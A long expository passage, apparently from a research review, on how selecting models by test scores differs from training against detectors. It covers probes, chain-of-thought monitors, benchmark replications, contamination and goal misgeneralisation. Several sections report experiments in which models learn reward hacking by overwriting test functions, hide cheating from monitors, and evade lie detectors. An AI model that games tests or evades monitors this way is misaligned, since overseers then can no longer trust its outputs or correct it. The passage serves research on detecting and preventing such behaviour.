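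Another objection is that no training process is free of the test's influence. Ordinary training losses already contain many proxies for alignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that current methods reward outputs that look good to a human or AI judge, and Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that all training puts optimisation pressure on some proxy for the desired behaviour. If the test held back until the end resembles those judges, the misaligned models that reach it have already learned to satisfy something similar. In MacDermott's example, if only 50% of misaligned models fail instead of 90%, a passing model is aligned with probability 0.09/0.54, or 17%. The accuracy of a test therefore depends on how the models taking it were trained, and "held out" is a matter of degree, though using a test to choose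 models is still not equivalent to using it to train them.

### The best of ten checkpoints

Real developers also use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas blindly from a list. They usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. MacDermott agrees that this can overfit a validation set, but he considers the problem much smaller than overfitting to a training objective. The size of the validation-set effect is easy to calculate in a simple case.

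Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 500 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will on average score about 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 3.2 points too high, at 73.2%. On a fresh test it will average 70%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The 3.2 points are an adaptivity gap, the part of a test score that comes from tuning or choosing models on that test set. Here the gap comes entirely from choosing the highest score, since no checkpoint was trained on the test.

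With 100 checkpoints, the excess rises to 5.1 points. With ten checkpoints and 5,000 items, it falls to 1.0. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not if neighbouring checkpoints take the same test and miss mostly the same items. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the excess halves to 1.6 points. (Repeated comparisons on a public benchmark can produce the same kind of excess, with many developers doing the choosing.)

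Selection can still find a better model, but the developer will overestimate how much better it is. If the checkpoints' true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the winner will score about 4.5 points above the group's average, and half of that lead will be luck.

Selection does more damage when high scores come from a flaw in the grader, as they did for policy G, but there is a limit to how far it can amplify such a flaw. If one training run in a thousand produces a certain kind of model, the best of ten runs is of that kind at most 1% of the time, because that kind has to be among the ten. The same holds for best-of-*n* selection, in which a model produces *n* answers and a scorer picks one. Wahi cites a bound by Beirami and colleagues on how far this can move a policy from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for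 identical distributions and grows as they differ:

KL ≤ ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For 16 answers, the bound is 1.84. Training has no such limit unless developers impose one, so it can make behaviour that was once extremely rare the norm. But Wahi warns against ranking methods by distance alone. A small change can do a lot of harm if the grader misjudges something the model already does fairly often. If the grader stays accurate as the model changes, even a large change may do no harm.

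### One detector as a selector and as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), used the same detector in both ways. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, and a short program can check the answer exactly. The detector was a linear probe that predicted from the model's internal activations whether an answer would be correct. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it ranked the right one higher 98% of the time (this figure is the AUROC, where 50% is chance).

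Using the probe to choose among 16 answers to each puzzle raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Starting from the same trained model, Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the probe's estimate as the only reward. The estimate and the true accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps, then diverged. By the end, the probe's average estimate was 0.99, while true accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%.

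The probe had learned to associate correctness with a style of writing. In the model's earlier answers, stock phrases of careful reasoning correlated with correct arithmetic at 0.32. In a second run, which started from an earlier checkpoint, training on the probe's estimate put these phrases in every answer, and the correlation fell to 0.03. The probe's near-perfect accuracy applied to the earlier answers, which training had replaced.

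This closely matches MacDermott's distinction, but the selector chose among answers from one model, whereas he was writing about choosing among whole trained models. Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran the reward experiments only on a model with half a billion parameters, though selection still helped at 1.5 billion (by 8.6 points). They also tried using the probe to choose which half of the answers the model would learn from, while the exact checker supplied the reward. Accuracy did not collapse, but that may be because the reward came from the checker.

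In a larger system, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a monitor that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, they found in 2025 that when the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the model learned to cheat on coding tasks without making it obvious in its reasoning. Josh Levy objected that the monitor saw only the model's reasoning and not its actions, so hiding the intention was easier than giving up the cheating. A monitor that saw both might have had a better effect.

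### Which mistakes a model can learn to exploit

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested what makes a detector fail when it is used to penalise a model during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on programming problems where it could get full reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called reward hacking. They penalised outputs flagged by a detector, which was either a probe or a larger language model acting as a judge. They ran each condition ten times with the training data in different orders, and most of the penalised runs still ended in reward hacking.

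For comparison, Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors that had access to the correct verdict but gave the wrong one at random on 10% or 30% of outputs. These did as well as the real detectors or better, even where the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. A random mistake gives a model nothing to learn, because the same trick will usually fail next time. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, against about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The real detectors made systematic mistakes, so a model could learn which kinds of cheating they missed. MacDermott's figure of 90% accuracy is therefore enough to work out the result of using a test to select models, but not the result of using it to train them.

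Accuracy measured before training was also a poor guide to choosing between judges. Four judges scored similarly on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once a model was training against them. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B.

Wong and colleagues also compared penalising the flagged outputs with dropping them from training. With the probe, dropping them had one clear benefit. It avoided the shift in the model's internal activations that lowered the probe's scores under a penalty. Reward hacking still appeared when the outputs were dropped, in forms the probe had missed from the start. With a judge, dropping outputs was no better than penalising them. Dropping seems more like selection than penalising does, but cheating that the detector misses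 keeps its full reward, so the updates continue to strengthen it. MacDermott's developers avoid this because they test only after the updates are over.

A stronger penalty reduced cheating but made evasion more likely. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs degenerated until the model returned only wrong answers, in a form that kept the probe's score low.

If the problem is systematic error, a penalty based on whether the model actually cheated should work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested such a penalty, and cheating fell while honest performance kept improving. On two sets of programming problems outside the training distribution, larger penalties cut the rate of cheating from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. This isolates the cause, but developers need detectors because they don't always know whether a model has cheated.

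Imperfect detectors can also be good enough for training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports experiments by the research organisation FAR in which a lie detector helped to label the training data. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied over 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80%, or when training strongly penalised KL divergence from an honest starting model. The KL penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point, as best-of-*n* selection does automatically. Wong and colleagues likewise got much better results in two other tasks after switching to a stronger judge, flagging more outputs and using easier problems. When the model could gain reward by inventing facts in short biographies, the original judge had made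 no difference, but the improved set-up suppressed the inventions completely.

In terms of MacDermott's example, *c* is not always close to zero. Its value depends on whether training reaches honest behaviour more easily than behaviour that the detector misses.

### Whether a detector still works afterwards

If a penalty improves behaviour but ruins the detector, the developer has no way to check the result. Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, "the most forbidden technique" for this reason. Nanda replied that whether such training breaks the tools is an empirical question. He expected that developers could probably fit a new working probe after training against a fixed one. He was more worried about refitting the probe regularly during training, which he thought would improve the model's behaviour but might leave it with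 internal representations that no simple probe could read.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), experimenters in Zurich and Tübingen trained two models that complied with harmful requests, using a probe for harmfulness as part of the loss. One model had had its tendency to refuse removed, and the other had never had one. With a fixed probe, the models' activations moved across the probe's boundary and the probe loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful. When the experimenters refitted the probe after every update, harmfulness fell substantially. A similar experiment on honesty raised a third model's score on a test of lying under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

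Probes fitted after this training worked almost as well as those fitted before it, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. This counts against Nanda's worry about refitting. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) had also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy. However, the Zurich and Tübingen figures come from labelled example texts. They show that a model still represents harmfulness when it processes such texts, which is weaker than showing that a probe would detect the model's own harmful answers. The less harmful models had also not learned to refuse. They reinterpreted requests as innocent or, in a large share of cases, produced disrupted text, and at most 1% of their answers were explicit refusals. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

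Fitting a new probe requires examples with known labels. Without them, a developer has to rely on a detector that was not used to train the model. In a comment on Nanda's essay, Bronson Schoen argues that having such a detector matters most, because a model that behaves well according to the detector in the reward may just have learned to evade it. Nanda replies that "held-out detector" covers many tools, which need not all fail together.

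Two experiments got different results on whether training a model against one detector also makes other detectors less accurate. *hacktrace* (2026) penalised a model for cheating on programming problems, as judged by a simple detector based on word frequencies. The model changed its wording, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 (so it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones), and cheating returned to 46% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The paper's main detector, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheating. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, however, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30 to 34%.

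Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their judges or prompts may have been too weak. Another likely reason is that all four judges were language models given the same prompt, so they tended to make the same mistakes. In *hacktrace*, the model evaded the penalty by changing its words, and the detector that kept working did not depend on word frequencies. Keeping a detector out of training protects it only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the detector used in the reward.

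## Benchmarks rebuilt or re-examined to find the cause of a score

If choosing models by their scores on a test inflates those scores, the inflation should be largest on famous benchmarks, because many developers have compared models on the same items for years. One way to check is to build a second test by the same method and give it to the same models. But a lower score on the second test can have several causes, and comparing the two scores isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

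### Two image benchmarks rebuilt

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two benchmarks that test whether a model can name the object in a picture. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has ordinary photographs in a thousand classes. The study's models are long obsolete, but its method for breaking down a drop in accuracy applies to any benchmark.

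Let *S* be the original test set and *D* the distribution it came from, let *S′* and *D′* be the new test set and its distribution, and let *A* be a model's accuracy. Then

*A*(*S*) − *A*(*S′*) = [*A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*)] + [*A*(*D*) − *A*(*D′*)] + [*A*(*D′*) − *A*(*S′*)].

The adaptivity gap, *A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*), is how much better the model does on the old items than it would on fresh items from the same source. The distribution gap, *A*(*D*) − *A*(*D′*), comes from any systematic difference in how the old and new items were collected. The generalization gap, *A*(*D′*) − *A*(*S′*), is only sampling error here, because nobody used the new items to choose a model. With 10,000 pictures, it is unlikely to exceed one percentage point. Nobody can observe *A*(*D*) or *A*(*D′*), so only the sum of the three gaps can be calculated for a single model.

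Recht and colleagues tried to keep the distribution gap between CIFAR-10 and their new test set small. CIFAR-10's pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords. They traced the original pictures back to their keywords and matched the mix of keywords in the new set. The mix was not obvious, since the most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber". One author picked candidates, as paid students had done for the original, and another removed the unclear ones. They also removed near-copies of the original pictures, and they ran no model on the new pictures until they had a complete set of 2,000.

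For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The grids included some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in the original dataset and choose new pictures with a similar distribution.

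Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much earlier network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer ones come after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if tuning had inflated the scores, part of their apparent progress would exist only on the old items. A point gained on the old test would then be worth less than a point on the new one. They found the opposite:

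- CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Because both slopes were above 1, they attributed the lower scores to the distribution gap and concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They conceded that reusing the test could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount without changing the slopes.

Harder pictures alone can produce a slope of 1.69, even if newer models cope no better with unfamiliar pictures. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every picture has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and accuracy is Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* depends on the difference between skill and average difficulty. Making every picture harder by the same amount lowers *z* equally for every classifier. On CIFAR-10, one of the weakest models fell from 85.6% to 73.1%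 and the best from 98.4% to 95.5%, a fall of 0.45 in *z* for both. The better model lost fewer percentage points because it was closer to 100%, so these figures suggest neither more overfitting nor more robustness in newer models. On ImageNet, the fall in *z* grows slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best model. Slightly more overfitting in newer models could explain this, but so could a wider spread of difficulty in the new pictures.

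There is more direct evidence for a distribution gap on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, changing only the rule for selecting pictures, and removed wrongly labelled pictures from each set.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
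| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes the average score by 14 points, which is about the gap between the best and worst scores for almost all the neural networks tested. In the same experiment, the original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

The cause is less clear for CIFAR-10. When Recht and colleagues added half of the new pictures to one model's training data, its accuracy on the other half rose only from 84.9% to at most 85.4%. Networks that they trained to tell old pictures from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results suggest that the new pictures were not very different from the old, although 1,000 extra pictures in the first experiment and 3,200 in the second may have been too few to show a difference. Nine graduate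 students also labelled the pictures that were hardest for models, and did as well on the new ones as on the old.

### A bias in the new ImageNet

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the accuracy drop on Recht and colleagues' ImageNet replication to the way selection frequencies had been matched. Recht and colleagues had asked only about ten workers per picture, so each measured frequency was a noisy estimate of the share of all workers who would select that picture.

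Suppose seven out of ten workers select a picture. Its true selection frequency might be 0.6 or 0.8, with chance accounting for the difference. The lower value is likelier for a Flickr picture, because many of the Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, and the higher value is likelier for an original ImageNet picture, which had already passed a round of selection. Matching the two sets by measured frequency therefore pairs easier old pictures with harder new ones, even though the measurement errors average zero. This is the same winner's curse that affects the selection of checkpoints.

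Engstrom and colleagues calculate the effect in a simplified model. The true frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β* among the candidates, and one with parameters *α* + 1 and *β* in ImageNet. Matching with *n* workers per picture then produces a mixture in which a share *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*) has ImageNet's distribution and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With *α* = *β* = 2, the share distributed like the unfiltered candidates is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

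Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. The new pictures were therefore harder to recognise, although Recht and colleagues had measured them as slightly easier. The original data showed the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the original workers per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

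To estimate the drop without the bias, they weighted the new pictures to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies measured from forty workers are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model of the true frequencies lowered the estimate to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

About 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from a distribution gap that the replication created. The remaining 3.6 could be a further distribution gap or an adaptivity gap. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these because they would need a model's accuracy on new pictures from the original distribution. They suspect that some of the remainder is also bias, since workers differ in how readily they select any picture and their statistical model leaves this out.

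The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which becomes 1.01 ± 0.09. Even at the low end of that range, 0.92, about 2 of the 26 points gained between AlexNet and the best model would not carry over to new pictures, which is little overfitting for a decade of competition on one test.

### Leaked test items

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers. This is called contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes several ways test information can reach a model: samples from one source can end up in both the training and the test data, training items can be near-copies of test items, and developers can query the same test repeatedly. Searching the training data for exact copies misses questions that someone has paraphrased or turned into a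 new dataset.

The effect of leaked items on a score depends on how good the model is without them. Recht and colleagues found that about 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures were near-copies of training pictures, and that most models got almost all of these right. For a model with a score of 93%, they solve

0.93 = 0.92 × *a* + 0.08 × 1

to find its accuracy *a* on the other pictures, which is 92.4%. The copies had added only 0.6 points, far too little to explain a drop of 8. But a model that can answer only 30% of a hard benchmark would gain 5.6 points from the same share of leaked items.

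*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked whether test items had leaked into the training data. It compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. The check looked for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning in different words. A check like this covers only the training data that the researchers hold. If they started from a model that somebody else had pre-trained, that model may already have been trained on the test items.

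### Training on the type of task

A model can also score higher on a benchmark after training on the same kind of task, even if it has seen none of the items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and do not consider it cheating. Developers do it when they include question-and-answer exercises in pre-training, or when they choose the mix of pre-training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

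They tested 56 base models (models that have been through pre-training only) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has mathematical word problems. Developers had begun to describe such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023 and fitted

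*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pre-training, *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, *r* is the accuracy of guessing, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

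Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical exercises for GSM8K. The advantage of the newer models fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy still rose with computation, so a shared ceiling does not explain the smaller gap.

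Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, and comparing them by date cannot establish why their scores differ, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment using only the older models. They fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the practice material and compared them with the unchanged originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads were slightly larger than those of the newer models, so practice on the task is enough to produce a lead as large as theirs. When both groups then received the same further practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

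Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether the newer models had simply memorised questions. On the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, a model's answer is normally the ending it gives the highest probability. Scored this way, newer models were no better than older ones. When the researchers presented the same questions in the style of MMLU, listing the options and asking the model to pick one, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Since the questions had not changed, the advantage probably comes from skill with the format.

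Equal fine-tuning is a fair way to compare pre-training methods, but it is less useful to customers, who get the model as the developer ships it. Training on the test task makes the model better for customers whose work resembles that task, but for others the higher score is misleading, even though nothing was leaked.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study how publishing a benchmark's tasks affects what developers train for. In their mathematical model, an evaluator announces how it will score models, and a developer trains whichever model it expects to score best. Society, however, cares about performance on a larger set of tasks, some of them unknown to the evaluator. They prove that if the evaluator uses a fixed, published selection of tasks, the highest-scoring model may not be the best one for society, because the developer gains nothing by working on tasks that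 won't be in the test.

Their remedy is to draw the test tasks at random and keep them secret until the test. The developer then does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely each seems. If two models' performance on any one task differs by at most *B*, the loss to society is at most 4*B* times the total variation distance between the developer's expectations and the real importance of the tasks. This distance is 0 if the two agree exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common.

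If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each round, the developer gradually learns what to expect. Under further assumptions, including a developer who knows every task in *F* and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance, the loss after *t* rounds is at most

4*B* · *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|).

No loss can exceed *B*, so this limit rules nothing out once the evaluator has revealed more than a third of the tasks. In a simulation using 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the loss kept growing as the evaluator revealed tasks, but it shrank again if the evaluator kept adding kinds of task that the test had neglected. These results describe an ideally rational developer. Truong and colleagues do not test whether real companies behave this way.

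### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes determine the models' scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many unreleased models in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google in private tests between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

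To measure how much luck contributes, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If this is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high, by the same calculation as for the ten checkpoints.

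They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The 38-point difference could include a real difference in quality as well as luck, and the margins of error overlap. Their simulations are harder to use because one part of the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20.

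If the published score includes votes from the private test, it still includes the excess that came from luck. If the operators count only votes cast after the company chooses a variant, the luck averages out and only a real advantage with Arena's voters remains. Choosing among variants for that advantage is a legitimate way to find a better model, but the model may be better only at pleasing those voters.

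Private testing also gives companies data from Arena itself, which they can use to train on the test task. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of Arena's prompts that they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure the effect of such data, they fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget and varied how much of the training data came from Arena. Raising Arena's share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks.

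A high Arena score from a company with many private variants could therefore come from luck, from choosing a model that suits the voters, or from training on their prompts. The test with identical copies measures the effect of luck alone, and the fine-tuning experiment does the same for training data, but neither shows how much each contributed to any company's score. Singh and colleagues do not know whether the companies trained on the prompts they received. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

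### Tests that reject correct answers

A score can also be wrong because the grading is wrong. The estimate that 11.0% of accepted SWE-bench patches were incorrect came from checking solutions that had passed. Checking solutions that failed can reveal correct ones that were rejected. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI describes the audit on its page about the benchmark, and The Decoder reported it in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

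Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. If their tests accepted only the original programmers' solutions, a system that solved every problem correctly but differently would score 84%. The actual maximum is higher, because a faulty test may still accept some correct solutions. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the other 362 problems, since models fail more often where the tests are faulty.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests and leaks are separate defects, and fixing one would not fix the other, but they can interact. If a test requires a detail that the problem description does not mention, such as the name of a function, a model that has seen the original solution can pass, while a model that is better at programming but has not seen the solution will fail.

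### What a rebuilt benchmark can separate

Recht and colleagues propose that makers of future benchmarks collect extra items at the start and keep a second test set hidden for several years. If the makers divide the items at random between the published and hidden sets, both sets come from the same distribution and the distribution gap is zero. Any fall in accuracy on the hidden set beyond sampling error must come from published items leaking into training data or from developers using those items to tune and choose models. Comparing the fall between models that did and did not have the published items in their training data would help to separate these two causes.

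The hidden set would not reveal training on the test task, which raises scores on both sets equally. To detect that, an evaluator has to give every model the same fine-tuning, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, or change the test's format. The hidden set also would not reveal faulty grading if the same kind of test grades both sets, so someone has to examine the solutions.

Even a perfect replica repeats the original's choice of tasks. Average scores on the three new versions of ImageNet differed by up to 14 points, but the experiment doesn't show which version best matches the photographs that an app's users will take. That would require data about those users. Policy G, the imaginary coding system that writes code to fit weak tests, would score as well on a replica as on the original benchmark. Most of its code would still fail its users, even though the adaptivity, distribution and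 generalization gaps would all be zero.

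## Training experiments that change the data or the reward separately

Rebuilt benchmarks test already-trained models, so they reveal little about which part of the training produced a behaviour. To find that out, experimenters have to train models themselves, changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same.

### The same reward, with the coin moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the monsters to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

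Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. If it had died or got stuck, that would have been a capability failure. This was not reward hacking either, because the reward matched exactly what the developers wanted, and the agent scored badly on it in the new levels.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also defines goal misgeneralisation formally. Let *a*(*τ*) be the probability of a path *τ* averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and let *d*(*τ*) be its probability averaged over policies that pursue none. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and *a*(*τ*) > *d*(*τ*) on average over its paths. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's former location took a path about eight million times more probable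 under *a* than under *d*. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere took a path more than ten times as probable under *d* as under *a*. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so the paper's conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agents' behaviour.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, reports that an agent trained in this way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. That score alone would have been misleading, because a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time simply by running into it. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

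The agents' actual goal is also hard to identify, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level all coincided in training. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet its critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the component that chooses its actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

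Adding a few levels with a randomly placed coin to the training set greatly improved the agents' behaviour, even when these made up only 2% of the total. This changed the selection pressure without changing the scoring rule. When the coin is always at the end, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward. Taking the 55.5% baseline as a rough guide, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 44.5% of the random levels. Seeking the coin therefore earns the reward in only an extra 0.02 × 44.5% ≈ 0.9% of all levels, which was enough to produce the improvement.

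A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where it could appear was quite large. How much variety agents need therefore differs between games.

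In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line. After training, they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. This experiment is a real version of the imaginary maze with red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' paper. Nothing in the training data or the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the training algorithm.

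### The same data and reward, with a different random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) kept the data and the reward fixed and varied only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so copies two standard deviations below and above the average would score 14.9% and 24.5%.

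Distribution shift affected every copy and caused the fall from 75.9% to 19.7%, while underspecification caused the spread around 19.7%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere, because which one the pipeline returns is arbitrary.

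They contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which the wrong solution scores best on the training data. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so every well-trained copy should have learned to use them. With underspecification, a good solution and a bad one do equally well in training, so copies of the same model may differ in which one they learn.

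Choosing the copy with the highest ImageNet score would not have helped much with pixelated pictures, because the two scores were only weakly correlated, and the confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Even on ordinary pictures, two copies disagreed on about 16% of the pictures on average, despite having almost the same accuracy.

Starting from a shared pre-trained model did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier from one checkpoint. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In a similar experiment on skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types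 varied between copies, but the groups were so small that sampling noise could explain most of the variation.

If a researcher compares two methods by training one model with each, the better result may be due to the random seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical model of false claims in medical imaging. With this variation included, researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one method beats another.

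### The same problems, with a different reward

*Steering RL Training* kept the tasks fixed and changed the reward. It used the same set-up as Wong and colleagues, where Qwen3-4B can get full reward on programming problems by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. After training without a penalty for cheating, it cheated in 79%. With a penalty for every solution that an exact checker identified as cheating, the rate was about 0%. The problems and the loophole were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward.

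The experimenters also tried excluding every cheating solution from the updates instead of penalising it, so that none could earn a reward. The trained models still cheated 0.9% of the time, probably because a solution counted as cheating only if it failed the real tests. A correct solution that also overwrote the test function kept its full reward. The models continued to overwrite the function more often as training went on, and sometimes did so in solutions that were wrong. The effect was small and there were only three training runs per condition, but it illustrates how removing a bad outcome from training can leave in place the behaviour that leads to it.

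### Safety training that covers only chat

Bad behaviour learned in training can also spread to very different tasks. When experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, the model also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. This spread is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it can also result from reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses to train its production models.

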